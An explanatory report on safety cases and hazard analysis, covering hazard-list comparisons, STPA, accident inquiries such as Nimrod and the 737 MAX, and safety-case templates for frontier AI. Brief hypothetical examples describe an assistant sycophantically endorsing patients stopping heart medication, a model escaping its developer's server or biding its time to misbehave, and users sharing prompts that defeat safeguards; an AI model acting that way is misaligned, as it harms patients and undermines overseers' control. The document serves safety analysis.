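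They want researchers to spell out the steps by which a safety case might improve safety and test that theory against rivals. In their example, a company could justify aircraft software with a safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log or the documents that an aviation software standard requires. Researchers would check whether the engineers better understood how the software contributes to hazards, and whether the software caused fewer safety events over five years. One hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument makes very little difference for a rule-based wheel-braking system but reduces safety events when software taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself.

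If this is right, the argument matters most for novel systems, where engineers are also least likely to have a tried pattern. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly because writing one by hand improves engineers' understanding of their system, a benefit that automation could remove. This would favour bespoke arguments more directly, but they present it as a hypothesis for observational studies to test.

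### How far two teams' lists overlap

The completeness premise is somewhat easier to test than the value of an argument. Researchers can ask two teams to look for hazards in the same system and compare their lists. If both searches were nearly complete, the lists would be nearly the same.

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) had two teams look for hazards in a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each team consisted of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One team used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator goes through the steps of the work and asks what would happen if something went differently. The other used a healthcare version of FMEA, in which the team lists the ways each step could fail and rates the likelihood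 and severity of each failure. Both teams had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks.

The SWIFT team listed 61 risks in two hours, and the FMEA team listed 72 in six. Of the SWIFT team's risks, 17 also appeared on the FMEA team's list, 11 had a partial match there and 33 had none. Forty-two of the FMEA team's risks had no match on the SWIFT team's list. The FMEA team gave 12 risks its most serious rating and wanted to analyse them further. The SWIFT team fully identified none of these, and seven had no counterpart on its list, including a failure to make sure the patient understands a new dose.

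Some of the disagreement comes from wording. For example, the FMEA team had the single entry "Failure to document", while the SWIFT team had narrower ones. The two researchers who compared the lists also agreed only moderately at first on what counted as a match. But wording alone is unlikely to explain why 33 of the 61 risks were unmatched. The study can't show which method is better, because the teams had different members and different amounts of time.

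Both teams also missed problems that the service already knew about. Earlier investigations had identified poor communication with other services, particularly family doctors, as a key problem, but the lists barely mentioned it. The shared diagram showed only work under the service's direct control. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, even though the service takes blood samples.

The FMEA team discussed how well patients understood their treatment but set the topic aside because it did not readily fit the structure of the process. Only the narrower entry about new doses reached the final list. This is a small but direct example of a fixed structure excluding a hazard that the team had already thought of.

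Seven European teams that analysed the same ammonia storage plant agreed much better, as Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. Some teams worked down from possible accidents to their causes. Others used checklists or methods such as the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a group goes through the plant's drawings and asks what would happen if, for example, a pipe had no flow, too much flow or reverse flow. The scenarios the teams selected differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important hazardous events.

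The teams agreed far less about probabilities. Their estimates of how often the connection between an ammonia truck and its unloading arm would break ranged from about once in 270 years to once in almost seven million years.

Ammonia storage is a familiar technology, and most of its serious accidents begin with a leak. The teams also shared documents and could visit the site and question its staff. So independent searches can agree on the main hazards when people know the technology well. The study left out detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, roughly where the warfarin lists were weakest. A general-purpose model is probably more like the warfarin service, because its risks depend on what many people do with it and on organisations its developer does not control.

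### Comparing hazard lists with real incidents

Two teams can agree and still both miss the same hazard. Incident records provide a separate check.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, used such records to test two hospital teams' FMEAs on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The hospitals' incident database held 22 relevant reports from the three years to January 2009, and the teams had listed the type of failure in 13 of them (59%). Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure in the database, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body.

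Shebl and colleagues recruited the teams in 2009, when these reports already existed, so the teams could have found the omitted doses by checking the hospitals' own records. Either a pattern or a bespoke argument could require engineers to check such records. This would help less with a new kind of AI model, which has few past incidents.

In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) found similar limits in the process industries. They collected 69 incident descriptions, 51 of them from seven Finnish plants, and judged that analysts would have identified 55% of the contributing factors if they had applied HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods across the plant. The share was highest for physical causes, at 66%, and fell to 49% for human factors and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis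 of the state of the process were the hardest to identify.

These are judgements about what analysts would have found, not results from actual studies done before the incidents. Suokas and Pyy already knew what had gone wrong, so hindsight may have made some causes look easier to find than they were.

Suokas examined HAZOP in a 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, by having analysts study the same object independently and by comparing their results with accident data. The dissertation attributes omissions partly to the search procedure, which is more like a heuristic than an algorithm. The prompts help a team think of problems but do not take it through every possibility.

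The skill of the people involved therefore matters a good deal. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification* compared the worksheets from 16 HAZOP studies of similar facilities with the plants' engineering drawings. The number of safeguards in the drawings that also appeared in the worksheets varied significantly with the facilitator's experience. The comparison covered safeguards rather than hazards, but the safeguards should have been easier to find because they were already in the drawings.

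Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and conclude that neither HAZOP nor FMEA guarantees completeness. Potts and colleagues recommend using several methods and combining the results, but *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that 49 of 62 studies used a single method.

Engineers who write bespoke arguments usually rely on the same workshops and tables, so they inherit the same gaps.

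### STPA

Cameron and colleagues argue that only a "system approach" can cover plant, people and procedures completely. The best-known method of this kind is Nancy Leveson's STPA. It treats an accident as the result of inadequate control rather than a chain of component failures, and analysts use it to look for unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed.

The method has four stages. In the first, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in worst-case conditions. For the assistant that agreed with heart patients who wanted to stop their tablets, the loss is a patient's death, and the hazard is that a patient goes without necessary medicine and the doctor does not know.

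Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. The doctor prescribes tablets, and the patient reports symptoms. The assistant advises the patient. The developer retrains the assistant and receives users' ratings of its answers.

In the third stage, the analysts take each control action in the diagram and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the assistant's advice, the results might look like this:

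| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
| --- | --- |
| It does not happen | The assistant never suggests talking to the doctor |
| It happens and causes a hazard | The assistant says that stopping the tablets is sensible |
| It happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The assistant mentions the doctor only after the patient has stopped |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The assistant keeps endorsing a pause that the doctor meant to last three days |

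Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. Perhaps users gave higher ratings to answers that agreed with them, and the developer trained the assistant on those ratings. If ratings are the developer's only feedback, the developer will not learn that patients have stopped taking their tablets. The training process and the assistant both worked as designed, so a search for broken parts would find nothing.

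The four prompts in the table are as fixed as anything in an argument pattern, yet they can lead an analyst to a hazard that isn't on any list. But they work only on actions in the diagram, and the warfarin study showed how much a diagram can leave out.

There is some experimental evidence that STPA produces more safety requirements than older methods. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner then counted the software safety requirements the students derived and the types of requirement these covered.

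| Method | Average share of requirements | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Extra time does not fully explain the difference. The students took about a third longer with STPA than with fault trees but produced almost twice as many requirements. However, the students were beginners, and they were deriving requirements, not listing hazards. The percentages are also shares of the requirements found with all three methods combined, so a requirement that every group missed would not lower any score.

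*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to study the reliability of a service. They identified defects, and Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if the engineers had done the analysis at the outset. This is a good result for so little work, although the judgement about the incidents was made in hindsight.

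Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to AI. Rismani, Shelby and Smart (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked 30 industry practitioners for their first reactions to STPA and FMEA. They concluded that both could suitably structure assessments of social and ethical risks, but that companies would struggle to fit them into the fast-paced culture of machine learning. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) reports using STPA on text-to-image models, on algorithms that support clinical decisions and on a system that learns how much insulin an artificial pancreas should inject. The work led to PHASE, a hazard analysis guideline for machine learning practitioners, which its developers tried out in a graduate course and at workshops. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* concludes that analysts can use STPA to identify causes of harm that they might miss with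 a less structured approach.

These applications show that people can carry out STPA on AI systems. They do not reveal what proportion of the hazards it uncovers.

Trained models also make some of the steps harder. *RL-STPA* (2026) notes that the steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpretation when a neural network has learned its own way of controlling something. *ARGOS* (2026) raises a broader problem with automated hazard analysis tools for robots, which typically start from a fixed list of functions such as "navigate" and "lift". A robot that accepts instructions in ordinary language has no such list. If someone asks it to dry a wet jumper quickly, it might put the jumper in the microwave, and no analyst would have examined a "dry jumper" function.

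One way to cope with this is to write a constraint that doesn't name the capability. In STPA, analysts can invert a hazard to state what the system must never do. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives the example that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If the model outgrows them, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do. This constraint applies even to capabilities that nobody predicted, but somebody still has to detect them, and a capability that no test measures could go undetected.

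### Estimating the hazards nobody has found

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many hazards are missing, even if nobody can list them. Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many of the next catch are marked. Two teams searching for hazards can similarly check how many of one team's hazards the other team also found.

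Suppose one team finds 40 hazards in an AI model and another finds 35, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards there are, its 35 must be half the total:

Estimated total = (40 × 35) / 20 = 70.

Together, the teams have found 40 + 35 − 20 = 55 different hazards, so about 15 remain unseen.

Potts and colleagues made this calculation with their real lists, using a slightly corrected formula and counting each partial match as half a match. They estimated about 190 risks in all. The teams had found roughly 110 between them, so about 80 would have been missing from both lists. But the total would be around 150 if every partial match counted as a full match, and around 260 if partial matches weren't counted.

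The formula assumes that the teams work independently, that the set of hazards stays the same, and that every hazard is equally easy to find. The last assumption causes the most trouble. Suppose a model has 150 hazards, and each team has a 70% chance of finding each of 50 obvious hazards but only a 5% chance of finding each of 100 obscure ones. On average, each team would find 40 hazards, and about 25 of these would be found by both teams. The formula would then estimate a total of 64 hazards. The teams would have found 55 different hazards between them, so they would conclude that they had missed nine, when they had missed 95.

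The estimate is therefore stronger evidence when it suggests that a list is incomplete than when it suggests that the list is complete. If two careful teams list few of the same hazards, both lists are probably far from complete. If their lists are nearly identical, they may be complete, or both teams may have missed the same hazards.

A different estimate requires only one set of findings. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it during their codebreaking work in the Second World War. Suppose testers record 400 problems with a model and sort them into types, and 12 of the types occur only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next problem will be of a new type is:

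12 / 400 = 3%.

This is because 12 of the 400 findings are the only ones of their type. A finding picked at random and compared with the other 399 would therefore have a 12 in 400 chance of looking new.

If users then reported a million problems under the same conditions, about 30,000 would be of types not on the testers' list. This estimate doesn't show how many new types there are or how serious they are. The 30,000 reports could all concern one trivial bug, or they could include many different problems that could kill people. The estimate also depends on how the testers define a type. If they merged the 12 rare types into broader categories that they had already seen several times, it would fall to zero, even though they had learned nothing more about the model.

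The third calculation, the 3/N rule, applies when testing finds no failures. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. This is because the chance of passing all 10,000 tests at a failure rate of p is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. Over a billion uses, a failure rate of 0.03% would produce about 300,000 failures.

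The true number could be far lower, even zero. It could also be higher if the testers do not recognise every failure. For example, if they checked only whether the assistant stated a wrong dose, they would have passed every conversation in which it agreed with a heart patient.

### Why general-purpose models break the assumptions

All three calculations are more reliable for a product with a settled design and a known set of users. The developer of a general-purpose model can draw test conversations from last year's users, but next year's users may want quite different things. For example, a hospital might adopt the model for triage, or a school might let children use it.

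Some users also search for failures deliberately. A prompt that defeats the model's safeguards might be too unusual to appear in 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, but once somebody posts it online, thousands of others can copy it. The failures are then neither random nor independent, so a low failure rate in testing provides little reassurance about them.

Two teams looking for hazards may not be independent either. They may have read the same papers, started from the same published list of AI risks or asked the same chatbot for ideas. Their lists would then overlap more than independent lists would, and the capture-recapture estimate would be too low.

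A further difficulty is that testers might not record a new kind of harm as a finding. In the example of employers using a model to write job references, each reference might be accurate and well written. Testers who examined 400 references one at a time would find no problems, because the harm would appear only when most employers used the same model.

The set of hazards also changes. If a developer gives a model access to users' bank accounts six months after release, the access creates hazards that did not exist when the two teams made their lists. Even a perfect estimate of how many hazards the teams had missed would not have included them.

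## Accident inquiries into hazards that safety cases missed

Aircraft also acquire new hazards after they enter service. Design decisions made over twenty years introduced one into the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. The engineers who wrote its safety case missed a chance to deal with the hazard, which killed 14 people in 2006.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

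On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled from a tanker aircraft during a mission over Afghanistan. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* recounts that eleven minutes after refuelling, the crew reported a fire warning from the bomb bay, and smoke entered the cabin. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar and began to descend, but a Harrier pilot flying above soon reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

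Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the UK government's official inquiry and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot air duct in the aircraft's No. 7 Tank Dry Bay. The aircraft's makers had created this danger in three steps, fitting the duct in about 1969, extending it to supply extra air conditioning in about 1979, and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

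Quite possibly, nothing on the aircraft had broken when the fuel ignited. The UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, points out that the valve that probably released the fuel and the duct that ignited it were both working as designed.

### Hazard H73

The Ministry of Defence began requiring safety cases for its aircraft in 2002, when the Nimrod had already been flying for over 30 years. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod project team the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000.

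The fire hazard from the duct was on the hazard list, as H73. But BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", many with only a vague recommendation for further work, and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. According to the review's executive summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left in this state. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

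Much of the information in the safety case was wrong. It listed a fire detection and suppression system in the zone around the duct, but the zone had neither detection nor suppression. It also described the duct as in use only while the engines started, when crews routinely used it throughout the flight. The insulation around the duct had gaps and was in poor condition in places. The safety case put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours, although the fleet was having about 30 such leaks a year in 1988.

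People who flew or maintained the aircraft could have corrected much of this. But according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), none of those at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

The analysis omitted the probable source of the fuel, a valve just forward of the dry bay, and nobody had identified the risk of having the two so close together. This route to a listed hazard was new only in that the safety case omitted it. Earlier flights had already shown that the valve could release fuel during refuelling, and that fuel running back along the fuselage could seep in through joints further aft.

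### Whether reuse was to blame

There is little evidence that the Nimrod was a failure of fixed argument patterns. The inquiry's executive summary lists as causes rushed and badly managed work, unread reports, budget cuts and a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. It does not mention a reused argument pattern.

Reliance on old documents played a clearer part. The review described the safety case as an "archaeological" exercise, and Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that this meant finding design data and other historical records instead of critically analysing the aircraft afresh. Relying on old records could mislead engineers whatever the structure of their argument.

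Haddon-Cave did criticise fixed formats, complaining that military safety cases tended to follow "the same, repetitive, mechanical format" and that secretaries at consulting firms had prepared some of them. But this was one of a dozen shortcomings he found in military safety cases generally, and he did not blame it for the mistakes over H73.

Tim Kelly, who had introduced argument patterns with McDermid, gave a similar warning in 2008, which the UK government's manual summarises. Reuse can make safety cases routine, and reviewers should worry when every case in a field starts to look the same, because engineers may be forcing the issues into a previously accepted structure. Kelly also warned against claiming that all identified hazards are acceptably mitigated and then only pointing to the hazard log. The ALARP pattern permits a similar shortcut for intolerable risks.

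### Ariane 5 flight 501

Reuse contributed much more to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The project had no GSN safety case, but its engineers had reused software from Ariane 4, along with the reasons for thinking it was safe.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. One of the system's software functions aligned it before lift-off. On Ariane 4, this function kept running early in the flight so that engineers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the function still ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

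During that time, the software converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value always stayed within that limit on Ariane 4's flight path. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the value became too large and the processor shut down.

The engineers had considered this kind of error, examining seven conversions that could fail and protecting four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the computer, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For the value that overflowed, that reasoning was correct for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5.

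ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that the rocket's main and backup inertial reference systems failed together. Both ran the same software, so the backup protected against a broken component but not against a mistake in the program.

According to BTW Media, the overflow triggered the failure but does not fully explain it, because the specifications and tests had also failed to expose the problem. The engineers had left Ariane 5's flight path out of the system's specification, so a test against that specification alone could not have revealed the error. The planned unit tests in York's aircraft software trial had the same weakness.

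### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing did not present a GSN safety case for the 737 MAX either. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft under its own procedures, which include a hazard assessment. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, then killed 346 people (Bellamy, 2019). In both, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

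Boeing's engineers had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. They judged that this would not be catastrophic in normal flight because they assumed pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it quickly. The House Transportation Committee found that federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds, but that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator and had judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew in the first crash had to diagnose a fault in a system they did not know about while the faulty sensor set off other warnings.

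In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel, found that the documents Boeing submitted for certification had not evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". The panel also faulted assumptions Boeing made in designing the aircraft, according to *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet antistall system*.

The FAA (2022) lists three separate safety issues with MCAS: its reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent to which it could adjust the tail. These issues made each other worse. A pilot who corrected the first movement could face another within seconds because the same sensor was still wrong. Anyone who assessed only a single activation would have underestimated the danger.

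### The limits of accident inquiries

Investigators can reconstruct a chain of errors in detail, but because they start with a failure, it is hard to tell which errors were unusual. Suppose engineers reuse old material in 80 of every 100 safety cases, and this makes no difference to safety. About 80% of accident inquiries would still find reused material. To learn whether reuse matters, someone would also have to examine the safety cases of systems that never had an accident.

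Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard some of the same complaints that Haddon-Cave later made, including that operators relied on outside consultants and wrote safety cases mainly to comply with regulations. The overlap makes it more likely that these faults are common. But both inquiries followed a disaster, and neither counted the accidents that safety cases had prevented.

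Hindsight is another difficulty. Haddon-Cave concluded that engineers working with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks, which would have prevented the loss of XV230. This is convincing for H73, which was already on the list, but less certain for the valve, which stands out now because investigators know where the fuel probably came from.

Inquiries also lack a comparison group. Nobody wrote a second Nimrod safety case with a different method, so we don't know whether a good pattern or a better bespoke argument would have led to a different decision about H73.

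### Fallacies in three published safety arguments

Researchers can avoid selecting only disasters by reading safety arguments without waiting for an accident. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found eight publicly available arguments and chose three that they could follow without expert knowledge of the subject. Two reviewers read each argument separately, marked reasoning they considered faulty and then agreed on which passages contained fallacies.

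| Argument | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European air traffic as one system | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The totals count a passage once if both reviewers marked it, and they exclude one passage in the waste argument that the reviewers later decided was sound.

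In the first argument, 16 of the 29 fallacies were cases of "using the wrong reasons", in which the evidence does not support the claim. For example, four premises were meant to support a claim that the design of flight crew training was valid, but three of them stated only that somebody had specified various aspects of the training. The other fallacies included four hasty generalisations and four misleading uses of language.

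Fifteen of those 16 cases repeated the same kind of inference, so the total of 29 overstates the number of distinct mistakes. The repetition also shows how a reusable pattern could spread an error, since engineers would reproduce any bad inference in it wherever they used the pattern. But a reviewer who noticed the error could correct every copy at once.

The third argument contained six misleading uses of language, four irrelevant points, two omissions of key evidence and two fallacies of composition, in which the author infers that a whole system is safe because its parts are. In one instance, the argument addressed safety region by region but omitted what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to another region. Kelly and McDermid's functional breakdown pattern would have required a claim about such interactions. This is a fairly clear case where a pattern could have exposed a gap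 in a real argument.

The waste argument was the most convincing of the three, although it had to cover at least ten million years. Its authors assumed that future people who disturbed the site would have roughly present-day technology. Greenwell and colleagues could not easily see how to avoid this assumption, but they noted that unforeseen inventions could make the analysis irrelevant. They also criticized the argument's authors for not explaining which scenarios the expert panel had rejected and why.

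These counts are rough. The two reviewers agreed on only four of the 29 fallacies in the first argument, partly because one of them stopped marking repetitions. The two air traffic arguments were preliminary versions, and the reviewers judged only the reasoning, not whether the systems were safe. Still, the study shows that published safety arguments can contain flawed reasoning that no accident has exposed.

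Greenwell and colleagues later classified 33 fallacies that might occur in safety arguments. One of them, arguing from ignorance, applies directly to the completeness premise. An engineer commits it by claiming that the hazard list is complete because nobody has found evidence of other hazards. The claim is not fallacious if the engineer can cite a sufficiently exhaustive search that found none.

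### Four types of failure

The failures in these cases fall into four types, although some of them could fit more than one.

| Failure | Type |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody identified the risk from the Nimrod's fuel valve | Never listed |
| The regional air traffic argument omitted handovers between regions | Never listed |
| BAE Systems left H73 "Open" and "Unclassified" | Listed but not assessed |
| The air traffic argument gave little evidence that training was valid | Listed but not assessed |
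| The Nimrod project team rated H73 "Tolerable" | Assessed under a false assumption |
| Boeing expected pilots to counteract MCAS quickly | Assessed under a false assumption |
| Ariane 5's engineers treated identical software as a backup | Assessed under a false assumption |
| Ariane 5's engineers kept an unprotected conversion from Ariane 4 | Carried over from another context |

Patterns are most useful against hazards that engineers listed but did not assess. The ALARP pattern assigns each hazard to a branch by its risk level, so the Nimrod's unclassified hazards would not have fit in any branch. Software like Denney and Pai's could automatically reject a table with missing values. A bespoke argument could include the same check, but its author would have to think of it. Neither check would have helped much if nobody had read the result, and BAE Systems' reports did mark the gaps.

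A complete table also would not have stopped the project team from entering "Tolerable" for H73, because a pattern does not check whether the values entered in it are true. A pattern can help by requiring engineers to write down their assumptions and how they tested them, for instance by timing ordinary pilots who do not expect a fault. But it can also do harm if it contains a standard assumption. Boeing's expectation about pilots was consistent with general guidelines, which may have made testing it seem less necessary. An engineer who wrote a bespoke argument and relied on the same guidelines would have made the same mistake.

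A pattern is less likely to stop engineers from omitting a hazard. A goal about interactions would have covered the handovers between air traffic regions, and it might have led the Nimrod engineers to ask whether refuelling could bring fuel near the hot duct. They would still have had to check which parts of the aircraft were close together. A pattern could also cause omissions if engineers copied the hazard list from an earlier system along with the structure. Engineers writing a bespoke argument would avoid that temptation, but they could still overlook the same hazards.

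Patterns can most directly cause failures of the fourth type, because they are meant for reusing one system's reasoning in another. Kelly and McDermid's remedy was to document the conditions under which a pattern applies. For Ariane 5, such a condition might have been that the new rocket's horizontal velocity stays within Ariane 4's range. Checking it would have required comparing the two rockets' flight paths.

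A fresh argument would not necessarily have prevented the Ariane failure, because its author could still have cited the software's good record on Ariane 4 as evidence. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message on a system safety mailing list, criticises a similar problem in the software safety standard IEC 61508, which it says sets weak requirements for justifying previously used software as "proven in use" for a new purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model takes a similar risk if it retrains the model but relies on earlier test results, even if it rewrites the whole argument around them.

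### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, objects to safety cases in general in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) places confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies. People arguing that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and may explain away evidence that it is not. Regulators who read the argument may then adopt the same thinking when they should challenge it.

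The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a related "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so, and gives the Nimrod as an example. The example fits Haddon-Cave's finding that the people involved believed the aircraft was safe before they began the analysis. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research indicating that producing a safety case free from confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

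Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any regulation. Britain introduced its offshore safety case rules after 167 workers died in the Piper Alpha disaster, so a poor safety record can be the reason for requiring safety cases. It would be fairer to compare similar offshore operations with and without them.

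Habli and colleagues, who advocate safety cases, agree with Leveson that confirmation bias is a credible risk. But they reject objections that rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They also point out that one could ask the same questions about any safety activity.

Ladkin, in the mailing list discussion *NYTimes* (2014), asked why the people who assess civil aircraft do not suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a big problem. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* adds that some companies present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases, and reports seeing no systematic bias in how the assessors approach it. Ladkin's question is less persuasive after the 737 MAX, because optimistic assumptions got through civil certification too. But the 737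 MAX also supports his broader point that safety cases are not the only source of the problem.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", bringing the work in-house and giving front-line operators and maintainers a major role. He agreed with Kelly and McDermid that engineers should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", and should indicate where more work is needed.

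Many argument patterns still start from the claim that the system is safe, which invites the bias that Leveson describes. A pattern's author could replace that claim with a requirement that engineers report any hazard they have not controlled. Everyone who later used the pattern would then start by asking which hazards remain uncontrolled, whereas someone writing a bespoke argument would have to decide to ask this themselves.

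## Safety case templates and sketches for frontier AI models

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed using a different form of Haddon-Cave's "Risk Cases" alongside safety cases. A developer would submit a safety case, independent experts would write a risk case against it, and regulators would read the two together, in effect putting the AI system "on trial". Clymer and colleagues shared Leveson's worry that safety arguments often leave out important threats and that reviewers may not notice.

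Most of their paper is about the arguments the developer could make. Many of the templates that followed started from its categories and from those that Buhl and colleagues set out later that year.

### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Clymer and colleagues explain their four types of argument with an analogy about a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber represents the AI system, and the theft represents a catastrophe.

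| Argument | Why the robber will not steal the diamond | What the developer must assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inability | The robber is an infant | Testers look for dangerous uses about as well as malicious users would, their tests reveal what the model can do, and it will not gain the missing abilities later |
| Control | The robber is in jail | Neither users nor the model can get around the restrictions, and nobody can steal the model and run it without them |
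| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | The model will behave in use as it did in tests, even on rare inputs, and is not waiting for a good moment to misbehave |
| Deference | The head of the security service says the diamond is secure | AI advisers judge safety at least as reliably as human decision-makers and report their judgements honestly |

In Buhl and colleagues' shorter list, a developer can argue that the system is not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm, that effective safeguards are in place, or that the system will not use its dangerous capabilities. Both groups expected developers to start with inability arguments. Clymer and colleagues predicted that developers would then move down the table as AI systems became more powerful.

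None of the four types specifies a hazard, so a developer could reuse any of them for a harm nobody has thought of yet. The developer identifies hazards in the surrounding procedure, which Clymer and colleagues modelled on methods such as FMEA. In an early step, the developer replaces the vague claim that the system will not cause a catastrophe with specific unacceptable outcomes, such as the model leaving the company's server. In the rest of the safety case, the developer argues that these outcomes will not occur. If the developer misses an unacceptable outcome, the argument has the same gap as the ALARP pattern.

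### How inability can cover an unlisted route

An inability argument can still do something that a hazard-by-hazard argument cannot. Take a single harm, such as a blackout caused by a cyberattack. Let R be the set of all routes by which people could cause it with the model's help, including routes nobody has listed. Let d(r) be the capability the model would need for route r to work. If the model's capability is a, it cannot help cause the blackout as long as:

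a < d(r) for every r in R.

The developer can establish this by checking a single route, provided it is the easiest. That is enough even though the claim, like the completeness premise, covers routes nobody has listed.

Suppose we measure a model's capability by how long a skilled person would need for the hardest task it can finish. In this invented example, the model can finish two-hour tasks, and the three routes on the developer's list require tasks of 20, 50 and 200 hours. An unlisted route would break the argument only if it required a task of two hours or less, so one that required a five-hour or 100-hour task would make no difference.

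Clymer and colleagues use the term "margin of safety" for the gap between what a model can do and what would be dangerous, and suggest measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous tasks. The margin shrinks as models improve. A later model that can finish 15-hour tasks can complete the unlisted five-hour route, even though it still can't complete any of the listed ones.

An inability argument therefore still depends on a completeness premise, but a weaker one. The developer can miss any number of difficult routes but must still justify claiming that no unlisted route is much easier than the easiest listed one. Clymer and colleagues concede that testers "will inevitably miss threat vectors" and ask them to show that they are "sufficiently competitive" with the people who might misuse the model.

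The calculation also treats capability as a single scale, but a model may be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. In their 2026 paper on understanding, Barrett and colleagues list a related doubt about one inability argument. The model might use strategies no human would, they note, so comparing it with human ability could understate the risk.

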